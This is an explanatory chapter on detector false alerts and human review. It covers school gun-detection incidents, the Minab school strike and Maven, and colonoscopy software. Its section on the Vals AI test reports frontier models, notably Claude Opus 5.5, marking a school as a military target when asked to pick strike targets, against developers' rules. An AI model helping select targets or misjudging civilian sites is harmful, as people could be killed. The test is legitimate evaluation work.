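A vision-language model can check each alert before a person sees it. It is too slow to run on millions of tiles but can easily handle a few thousand alerts. The software crops the image around the alert, draws the box and prompts the model to judge whether the object is inside, as *DetPO* did with a model's own boxes. The prompt can also include written context, such as the pixel size or the date of the picture.

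A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the detector. Suppose a model checks the 354 missile-site candidates and accepts 95% of real sites and 20% of false ones. It would leave about 15 real and 68 false candidates, raising precision from 4.5% to 18%. Adding another check with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would raise precision to about 52%. Asking the same model the same question twice would help much less, because a model that mistakes a ring of tracks for a missile site once will probably do so again, a problem the wildfire system had with islands.

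The checker is more likely to catch a mistake if it has a different view from the detector's, such as a wider area or an earlier picture of the same place. The question should not be leading, so "What is in the box?" is better than "Is this the truck that the detector found?" Telling the model that the place is a military base may help it interpret a vague shape, but may also make it more likely to mistake other objects for military vehicles.

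An operator can measure these effects by running the model on a few hundred alerts that people have already judged, once with the added context and once without. If the context makes the model accept more false alerts at military bases, or reject more real targets elsewhere, it may not be worth adding even if it improves results on average.

### When context misleads

Experiments with edited pictures show that misleading context can cause both misses and false alerts. Classifiers often misnamed aeroplanes that Li had placed on buildings, and sometimes named objects that Bersch and colleagues had removed from the picture. Those programs had learned to use the background without being designed to. A developer who deliberately adds context can make both errors more common.

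Average results may not reveal the damage, because most targets are in their usual places. For example, a test set of 1,000 targets might have 980 in usual places and 20 in unusual ones.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Found in usual places | 882 of 980 (90%) | 931 of 980 (95%) |
| Found in unusual places | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Found overall | 898 of 1,000 (89.8%) | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) |

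The context clearly improves overall recall, but it is a poor choice for someone looking for smugglers, newly arrived species or hidden vehicles, because those targets are the most likely to be somewhere unexpected. A test of added context therefore needs the same separate groups as a test for shortcuts, including images of places where targets usually appear but none is present, such as empty launch pads and harbours without ships.

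Storing the image score and the context score separately also lets an operator see when an alert ranks low because the animal is rare in the area, and override the ranking if the records are old. Alerts with a high image score and a low context score deserve particular attention, since they include both the most convincing look-alikes and the real targets that the records do not predict. If the system must discard some of these alerts automatically, someone should regularly check a random sample of them.

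## Setting up human review

In many systems, a person makes the last check before anyone acts on an alert. People can recognise objects that the detector was not trained on, and they can call a school or look up who owns a building. But they also get tired and make mistakes. Their decision only helps if it reaches whoever is about to act.

### How long the checking takes

The million-tile search described earlier produced 1,019 alerts, of which 19 were correct. At 30 seconds each, one person needs about 8.5 hours to check them all. At five minutes each, the job takes 85 hours, or more than two working weeks. Finding each real target takes, on average, 27 minutes of review at the faster speed and about four and a half hours at the slower one.

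Reviewers need more time per alert when the false alerts closely resemble the target. In the search for Chinese missile sites, reviewers spent little more than a second on each candidate and still rejected nearly all the false ones. Deciding whether a truck belongs to an army or a bakery could easily take five minutes, because the reviewer has to look at earlier images and records.

An operator can combine the two speeds by reviewing every alert quickly and then the remaining ones slowly. Suppose a 30-second look removes 90% of the false alerts and keeps 18 of the 19 real targets. Five minutes on each of the remaining 118 alerts adds just under ten hours, for a total of about 18 hours instead of 85. Reviewers should reject only obvious mistakes in the first round, since nobody will look at a rejected alert again.

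### Why people miss rare targets

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered artificial pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. The share of tools they missed was several times higher when tools were rare than when they were common, although the tools were no harder to see.

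Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people who answer "no" almost every time start to answer too quickly, then notice the mistake soon after. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more difficult searches, closer to real luggage screening, and many of the extra misses remained even when people could correct themselves. Review software should still have an undo button, since it takes little work to add, but operators shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

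A detector already makes targets less rare for reviewers. One in every 54 alerts is a real target, compared with one in every 50,000 of the million tiles. Removing more false alerts before the review may therefore help people catch more of the real targets, as well as save time.

The operator can also plant known targets in the queue. Adding 92 of them to the 1,019 alerts would raise the share of real targets from 1.9% to 10% and add about 46 minutes of work, at 30 seconds each. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert pictures of weapons into images of bags. But planted targets may make reviewers accept more false alerts, so the operator should check for that. The software must also remove every planted alert before anyone acts on it.

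### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied it with a simulated flying task. Some volunteers had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users were more likely to miss the event than volunteers without the aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the instruments contradicted it. Automation bias is also a concern in radiology and in the use of targeting software.

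A reviewer who trusts the detector too much will accept false alerts and may stop looking at the parts of the picture it hasn't marked. When real targets are rare, reviewers tend to reject too many alerts instead. The two effects need not cancel out, because a reviewer might accept a false alert with a score of 0.9 and dismiss a real target with a score of 0.3. A test of reviewers therefore needs known false alerts with high scores and known targets with low ones.

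### When the pair does worse than one alone

Adding a person does not always improve on the program alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

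The losses were mainly in tasks where someone chooses between given answers, as a reviewer does with an alert. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains. The combination of people and AI tended to beat either alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but involving people tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

Suppose a program judges 900 of 1,000 alerts correctly, and a person working alone would get 800 right. The person reviews the program's answers, corrects 50 of its 100 mistakes, and wrongly overturns 90 of its 900 correct answers. Together they get 860 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. To improve on the program's results, the person has to be able to tell which of its answers to doubt.

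An average over many tasks cannot show whether human review will help in a particular control room. An operator can test this by having people judge several hundred old alerts, with and without the program's answers, and comparing both sets of results with the program's own. Even if the program alone is more accurate, total accuracy may be the wrong measure. A reviewer who causes a few more misses but prevents most of the wasted trips could still be worth having, depending on how serious each kind of error is.

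### What reviewers see, and in what order

The simplest display is a crop, an enlarged picture of the object alone. Enlargement matters. In one online experiment, 417 people searched aerial photographs for objects such as ships, aircraft and tennis courts, in a task with no zoom button. They found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their marks were wrong. Small targets were harder to find, and in a second experiment, so were unclear ones.

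But a crop also removes the surroundings, which experts often needed when labelling methane plumes in Pennsylvania. A good default is to show the crop next to the whole scene, with earlier images and a map one click away. For a video camera, the earlier images come from the seconds before the alert and may show someone taking a clarinet out of its case.

Surroundings can mislead people as well as programs, so it helps to have reviewers say what they see before they learn what the detector reported. Reviewers know that the detector found something, but the software can hide the category and score at first. It can display the question "What is this person holding?" and reveal "gun, 90%" only after the reviewer has answered. If the answer doesn't match the detector's category, a second person reviews the image. This takes longer and adds little for alerts that anyone can reject at a glance.

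The benefit of using two readers depends on how the operator combines their answers. Suppose each reader accepts 90% of real targets and 5% of false alerts, and their mistakes are unrelated. The results for the 1,019 alerts would be as follows.

| Rule | Real targets accepted, of 19 | False alerts accepted, of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 17.1 | 50 | 25% |
| Both must accept | 15.4 | 2.5 | 86% |
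| Either may accept | 18.8 | 97.5 | 16% |

Requiring both readers to accept an alert makes sense when acting on a false one would do great harm. If the next step is easy, such as taking another photograph, one reader's acceptance is enough. A third reader could settle the roughly 98 disagreements. In practice, two people often misread the same blurred shape, so the real benefit will be smaller than in the table, and smaller still if the second reader can see the first one's answer.

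### Two surveys in Peru

Sakai and colleagues (2024) used a program to search aerial photographs of the Nazca desert for large figures that people made about two thousand years ago by clearing stones from the ground. Archaeologists then screened the program's suggestions, rejected most of them, and visited promising places on foot. The survey nearly doubled the number of known figures.

This review was easier than most because the reviewers were specialists, the figures would still be there later, and a false alert wasted only a little time at a screen or a walk in the desert. The visits were also far more reliable than looking at the same photograph again.

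A second survey, in Peru's southern highlands, allows a direct comparison between people and a program. Trained specialists had searched satellite pictures of the region by eye. Separately, researchers trained a classifier to pick out 77-metre-wide squares of ground containing the remains of old buildings. The two surveys overlapped across about 3,000 square kilometres.

The specialists had recorded 742 places that were also visible in the program's pictures. The program found 453 of these and missed 289. It also reported 1,031 places that the specialists had not recorded. The researchers checked these, accepted 315 and rejected the other 716, which showed modern buildings, rocks or other natural features.

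| | Specialists | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share found of all 1,057 known places | 70% | 73% |
| Share of reports that were false | probably under 1% | 48% |

Neither search was enough by itself. The specialists made very few false reports but missed nearly a third of the known places. Boredom may have contributed, because only about 5% of the squares they searched held anything. They also had to judge whether a herder's buildings were still in use, and after looking at many modern farms they may have stopped noticing the ruined parts. Boredom couldn't affect the program, but nearly half of its reports were wrong.

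Both recall figures are probably too high, because the total leaves out places that both searches missed. The specialists had found 453, or 59%, of the roughly 768 real places that the program found. If the two searches missed places independently, both missed about 200 places that are visible in the pictures, whereas the researchers expect very few. The number would be higher if the places that are hard for people are also hard for the program. For this comparison, nobody visited the 315 places that only the program found, so some of those could be wrong.

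The order in which people and the program search matters. The specialists had searched without seeing the program's answers, so its 1,031 additional reports worked as an independent second search. The researchers also suggest using the program first to remove squares that are almost certainly empty. That would save more time and keep people alert, since they would find something more often. But nobody would look at the places the program missed, and in this survey it missed 289 that people had found.

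### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

School staff who receive a gun alert have minutes to make a decision, while archaeologists can take weeks. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from a company called Omnilert to search security-camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and call the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

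On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*, an account of the lawsuit the students later filed, the alert had a score of 90%, and Omnilert's own monitoring team, the first human check, mistakenly approved the image before forwarding it.

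The second one worked. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police sergeant had looked at the alert and cancelled it. According to the lawsuit, they could see that the object was a bag of crisps.

The alert had also gone to the school's principal. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in this way on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation.

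At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". This was 17 minutes after the cancellation. The lawsuit says that officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun.

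School officials and the students' lawyers disagree about what the principal knew. School officials said she was unaware of the cancellation, and she told the inspector general that she noticed it only after speaking to the police. The students' lawyers say she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. The students sued in November 2026, and no court had ruled on these claims when the news reports appeared.

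*US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' summary of reporting by Ars Technica, reports that she wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is right, officers responded as if to an armed person even though she had expressed doubt. The lawsuit also claims that the officers drew their guns without first looking at the picture they had. Passing on the picture therefore wasn't enough, because nobody had the job of checking it again.

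Accounts also differ on what set off the software. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security System*. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than the bag. The student told The Baltimore Banner that the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

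Omnilert at first told CNN that the process "functioned as intended", in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. This is true only up to the point when the safety officials cancelled the alert. After the students sued, the company told WMAR-2 News that the incident "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that it has people review anything that could be a gun because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome.

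Under that policy, the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the rest as false positives. Some of them may have been correct detections of real guns that posed no emergency, such as a police officer's pistol. Either way, reviewing every alert is much easier to justify than sending armed officers to each one, which would make sense only if a missed gun were at least 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary armed response.

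Human review cannot catch guns that the software never reports. Antioch High School in Nashville was also using Omnilert when a student shot and killed another there in January 2025. No alert reached a reviewer. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble After It Fails to Spot Armed Student* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the gun was not visible to the cameras.

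### The clarinet in Florida

In the second case, the reviewers themselves made the mistake. On 9 December 2025, software from ZeroEyes reported a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). The school went into lockdown.

The supposed gunman was a student in camouflage clothing with a clarinet. He was holding it like a shouldered rifle, according to a police report cited in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025). The reviewers may have accepted the alert because his pose and clothes both suggested a gunman. A view of the whole scene can encourage this kind of mistake, and a close-up of the clarinet might have been more useful.

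The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun. It was a clarinet.* (2025) reports that police had heard a man in the building was pointing a suspected weapon down the hallway. An officer searched classrooms but could not find him or hear any disturbance. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument.

The image that had persuaded the first reviewers therefore raised doubts when other people looked at it. A second reviewer might have prevented the lockdown, though the dispatchers had an advantage because the officer had already found nothing wrong. A second review also takes time, and the delay could lead to deaths if the gun is real. One compromise is to start with a precaution that is easy to reverse, such as locking the outside doors, while another person examines the image. Police could start driving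 to the school at the same time, provided they know the alert is still under review.

ZeroEyes defended the decision to send officers. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, said this was better than not responding, according to a summary of press coverage in Particle.news' *AI Alert Triggers Florida School Lockdown After Clarinet Is Mistaken for a Gun*. He leaves out a third option, which was to look again before sending officers. Many people would agree with him if there were only two choices, but looking again eventually revealed the mistake.

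GDN Online's *Florida school on lockdown after AI system mistook clarinet for a gun* reports that the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. That may prevent a few alerts, but children will still carry long, dark objects around schools, so reviewers have to be able to recognise them.

### Making a cancellation reach everyone

At Kenwood, the reviewers reached the right answer 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's officer, but the district communicated it poorly. The alert and its cancellation arrived as separate messages, so someone could study the first without noticing the second. A safer design would give each alert a single page that always shows its current status, so anyone who opened the video after the cancellation would see "cancelled" across the top. The inspector general recommended a step in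 this direction, asking staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

The inspector general also asked the district to review how many people receive alerts. If this alert had gone only to the reviewers, the principal would have had nothing to report. But under that arrangement, staff in the building would learn about a real gun later. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes. Also, nobody would be able to contradict a reviewer who wrongly cancelled an alert. A district can still warn staff immediately, as long as the message says that the alert is unconfirmed and names the person to call.

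Someone who disagrees with a cancellation needs a way to object. The principal may have thought she saw a gun, and forbidding people to question the reviewers would be dangerous if the reviewers were wrong. Baltimore County now tells administrators to take such concerns to the district's director of school safety or its director of schools, who should know the alert's status. Police dispatchers could also check the status with the safety office whenever they receive a report based on a camera alert.

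Cancellations must also reach officers who are already on their way. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general found that the school district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. In Florida, the dispatchers could correct the report because they were in contact with the officer in the building. A district can test this by issuing a practice alert one evening, cancelling it two minutes later, and asking every recipient, including the police dispatcher, whether the alert is still active. The police need to know about the test beforehand so they don't send a patrol car.

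## Military targeting: when a civilian building is marked as a target

Armed forces dealt with false alerts long before neural networks. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He explained to The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

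Petrov had no better picture, so he reasoned from what a real attack would probably look like. A small first strike was unlikely but possible, so he could have been wrong. Still, his reasoning was a useful check on the satellites because it did not depend on them.

A high confidence score can discourage this kind of doubt. In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on pictures from one sensor, which showed a single missile at an oblique angle. They then tested it on pictures from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25% of the time, although its scores implied 90%. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

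### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian authorities said 168 people were killed. Amnesty International could not confirm that number because it had no access to the country, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*. A Bloomberg investigation in September put the number at more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

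The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

Whoever planned the strike had evidently chosen the school building as a target, and poor aim does not explain the hit. Human Rights Watch found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures across the site, a pattern that points to accurate guided weapons. Amnesty International measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest other building hit.

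Satellite pictures show how the site had changed, and press reports describe what happened to the military's record of it.

| Date | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | The building stands inside the compound's outer wall | Amnesty International |
| February to September 2016 | A new wall separates it from the compound, a street entrance opens, and two watchtowers disappear | Human Rights Watch |
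| By August 2017 | The yard has the lines of a football pitch | Human Rights Watch |
| 2018 | A picture shows brightly painted walls and play markings | Bloomberg, via NDTV |
| 2019 | Analysts note the changes in a system with no link to the main target database | Bloomberg, via NDTV |
| 1 December 2025 | People are visible in front of the school | Amnesty International |
| February 2026 | The target database still lists the site as an IRGC facility | Bloomberg, via NDTV |

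A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty International that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. Amnesty International could not establish when it became a school. If she is right, the military label was correct when someone first recorded it.

The alert was therefore out of date, like the old "barracks" label in the invented example at the start. None of these accounts identifies a program that mistook the school for a military building in an image. Minab is therefore not a proven classifier error, though software may have helped to carry the old label forward.

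### How the old label survived review

The compound was probably what the US military calls a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the military reviews such targets, based on interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. People check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images in detail.

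The software looks for changes only after someone has noticed one, but a new wall is hard to notice without an older picture to compare. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a comparison at Minab.

The 2019 note could have prompted one. According to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its record.

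In June, The New York Times reported that the officials who prepared the strike had worked from seven-year-old satellite pictures in which no school appeared. Seven years before the strike was early 2019, when the dividing wall was already more than two years old and the pitch had been there for at least 18 months. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody understood what they meant. In the second case, a newer picture might not have helped the same reviewers.

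The reviewers also had little time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that the collapse of diplomatic talks had left only days to assess them. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 people three eight-hour days. That is a lot of work at short notice, but Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and analyse pictures for such lists. The deadline could explain a hurried final check, but not why the label had stayed wrong for years before the war.

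The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing harm to civilians, but it had cut their number by about 90%. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and the rules did not require it. One person checking 1,000 targets in three working days would have had 86 seconds for each, while a team of ten would have had about 14 minutes.

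The target still passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and Bloomberg's sources said confidence in the military label was high at every stage. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching a wrong label. If they work from separate information, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same database entry, they could all miss it close to 50% of the time, as a single reviewer would.

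### What part Maven played

The Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of input, including satellite pictures and intelligence records, and helps staff choose and rank targets. It also uses large language models. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the US military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021 and added language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

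Albergotti, writing in Semafor on 18 March, blamed people rather than AI. His sources said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site already on the list. He argued that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

In Bloomberg's September report, the software played a larger role. Officials said that the school, still labelled as an IRGC facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the system and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

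The two reports agree that people had failed to correct an old record, but differ on whether the software then led people to check less carefully. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff showed a form of automation bias by taking the lack of a warning as reassurance, although the system may not have been checking for the problem.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. After the strike, it reportedly added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February, but it does not show that Palantir had promised one. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users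 of such tools often expect something different from what the contract says.

Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom were familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Its account therefore has a stronger basis than the March report, which appeared soon after the strike. But the officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to shift blame onto the software, their colleagues or the staff cuts.

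The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, which might settle the matter. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been effectively complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the inquiry back until after the elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an account hostile to the government. In mid-November, a Pentagon official still declined to comment because of an ongoing investigation.

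A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, Hindustan Times reported. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The duty to verify applied regardless of what the staff expected of Maven.

Better object recognition would probably not have prevented the strike, because even a program that identified every object correctly would have left the school on the list if nobody had used it to question the database. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now old, but they are a good reason to check Maven's alerts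 for vehicles.

### A test with recent satellite pictures

In November, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, partly tested Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave general-purpose models real satellite pictures of the area around the school and asked them to mark and prioritise military targets. The whole study, which also used drone pictures, covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

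The satellite pictures were taken in 2024 and 2025, long after the wall went up. The models returned coordinates or boxes, and some requests limited them to three targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that a reply counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. One large box around both the compound and the school might therefore have counted, even if the model had not singled out the school.

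Each model received 32 queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of them (69%), according to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked the school when given the plain request.

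Here the pictures were current, so an old record cannot explain the result. The models found a real building but misjudged its use, even though a wall separated it from the compound. The earlier flour truck example involved the same kind of error.

The OpenAI models' scores of zero are harder to interpret, because a model can score zero by recognising the school, declining to answer or marking only a few other buildings. When Vals AI changed the instructions, the three OpenAI models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 queries, so they had evidently not recognised it reliably. Even under the plain request, no markings in 32 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 9%.

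The count also depends on how readily a model marks anything as a target. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its satellite responses, compared with 6% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Jaff and Ozerov link Anthropic's increase to the company's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how its models should behave, but the timing alone does not show that the revision caused it. Anyone using such a model should repeat their tests whenever the version changes.

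All 32 queries were about one place, Minab. Repeating them shows how consistently a model answers about that place, but gives little evidence of how often it would mark schools near other bases. To estimate that, a tester would need to query each model about many compounds, with and without civilian buildings, and record how many real military buildings it found.

The task was also much simpler than real targeting. The models had no intelligence records, legal review or human supervisor, and Vals AI did not test the versions that developers make for government use. Jaff and Ozerov state that they did not evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military work. The test is also not evidence that Opus 5.5 was used in the strike, which took place almost seven months before Reuters reported the model's launch in September 2026.

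Anthropic told Bloomberg that the uses in the study were "very clearly" against its rules, that it bans users who attempt them, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its spokesperson also said that the study measured image recognition, not competence in real military operations. That is a fair limit on the result, but a model asked to check a target would need image recognition. The company told TechCrunch that the results were "not acceptable" and that it had begun work on more safeguards before the study appeared.

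OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals AI simulated, suspends offending accounts and is developing more safeguards. Google said it does not design its models for this purpose and bans their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg, and the Pentagon said it does not comment on outside reports.

The study weakens Albergotti's argument but does not refute it. He had in mind software that compares old and new pictures or searches the web, while Vals AI asked models to pick targets. Asking the models "What has changed here since 2013?" might have produced better answers, but the study did not test that.

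### Context that would have exposed the error

Several kinds of information pointed to a school, and each could have entered the process at a different step.

| Step | Context | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target list up to date | Pictures from 2013 and late 2016, side by side | A new wall, a street entrance and missing watchtowers |
| Recording analysts' observations | A link from the 2019 note to the target database | A warning on the target's own record |
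| Checking targets before the war | Web searches, business listings and maps | A school at this location |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | A recent picture, viewed next to an old one | A walled-off building with a painted yard |
| Choosing the time of the strike | The local school week | Classes on Saturday mornings, when the missiles hit |

The best chance to catch the error came early, because an analyst who saw the new wall in 2016 had almost ten years to find out what was behind it, rather than the few hours available on the eve of the war. The analysts who noticed the changes in 2019 only needed their note to appear on the target's record, which would have taken no image recognition.

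A public listing would have been the most direct evidence that the building was a school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. The Los Angeles Times reported a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. Munitions also hit a medical clinic inside the compound, which the same check might have flagged. Human Rights Watch found a photograph of the clinic's sign that someone had uploaded to Google Maps in February.

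Such a check would add little work. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and a person spent an hour on each flagged target, the reviews would take 50 hours. However, public maps have gaps and mistakes, and an army could list a barracks as a school to protect it. A civilian listing should therefore stop a strike until someone has investigated, but a missing listing should never count as evidence that a building is military.

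If each target record also showed the date of the latest evidence confirming the site's use, software could list every target whose evidence was more than a year old. The date of the last review would not be enough, because staff had reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without correcting its label.

Even a small share of outdated labels matters in a large campaign. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If one label in a thousand had been wrong, American forces would have hit about 13 places by mistake.

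## Medical imaging

Hospitals use detectors to look for signs of disease in scans, X-rays and live video. Some false alerts take up less than a second of a doctor's time, but others put a patient through weeks of worry and a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for laboratory tests.

### Bowel folds and blood vessels

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the wall for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

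Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, reviewed 40 recorded examinations from a trial of the software. They found an average of 27.3 false alerts per examination during withdrawal of the colonoscope. About 88% came from the bowel wall, which can wrinkle into folds that bulge like polyps. The rest came from the bowel's contents, such as stool and bubbles.

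There were about 25 false alerts for every correct one, a precision of around 4%, but doctors dismissed most of the false ones immediately. Only 1.6 per examination needed a closer look, at about five seconds each, so they took up roughly eight seconds in total, or 1% of the withdrawal time.

*Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (2022) found that two brands of software produced similar numbers of false alerts, 25.5 and 25.7 per examination. The bowel wall caused nearly nine in ten of the false alerts from each brand. All the recordings came from one hospital, so the figures could differ elsewhere.

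Other trials report far fewer false alerts. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, found averages of 0.07 to 0.2 per examination in several of them. Some researchers count every box the software flashes on the screen, while others count only boxes that follow an object continuously or last more than a second or two. Over 90% of false alerts last less than half a second, so the total depends heavily on the counting rule. Software could hide these brief alerts from the doctor, but it might also hide some real polyps, because the polyps that doctors miss tend to be on screen for less time than those they find.

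The counting rule may also affect which cause looks most important. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* reports 52 false alerts, or 0.35 per examination, of which 29 were stool and 10 were folds. Folds may produce many brief flashes that a stricter count leaves out. But the rule cannot explain all the variation. In *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had doctors check every box, even if it appeared in a single frame, and recorded 809 false alerts in 627 patients, about 1.3 each.

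Hsieh and colleagues doubt that the eight seconds fully measure the harm of false alerts. Examinations with more alerts took longer, although a longer examination also gives the software more time to produce alerts. Constant alerts may tire doctors. In four of six trials, doctors using the software also took significantly more samples from growths that were not tumours, typically about twice as many. Liu and colleagues found no such increase in their trial.

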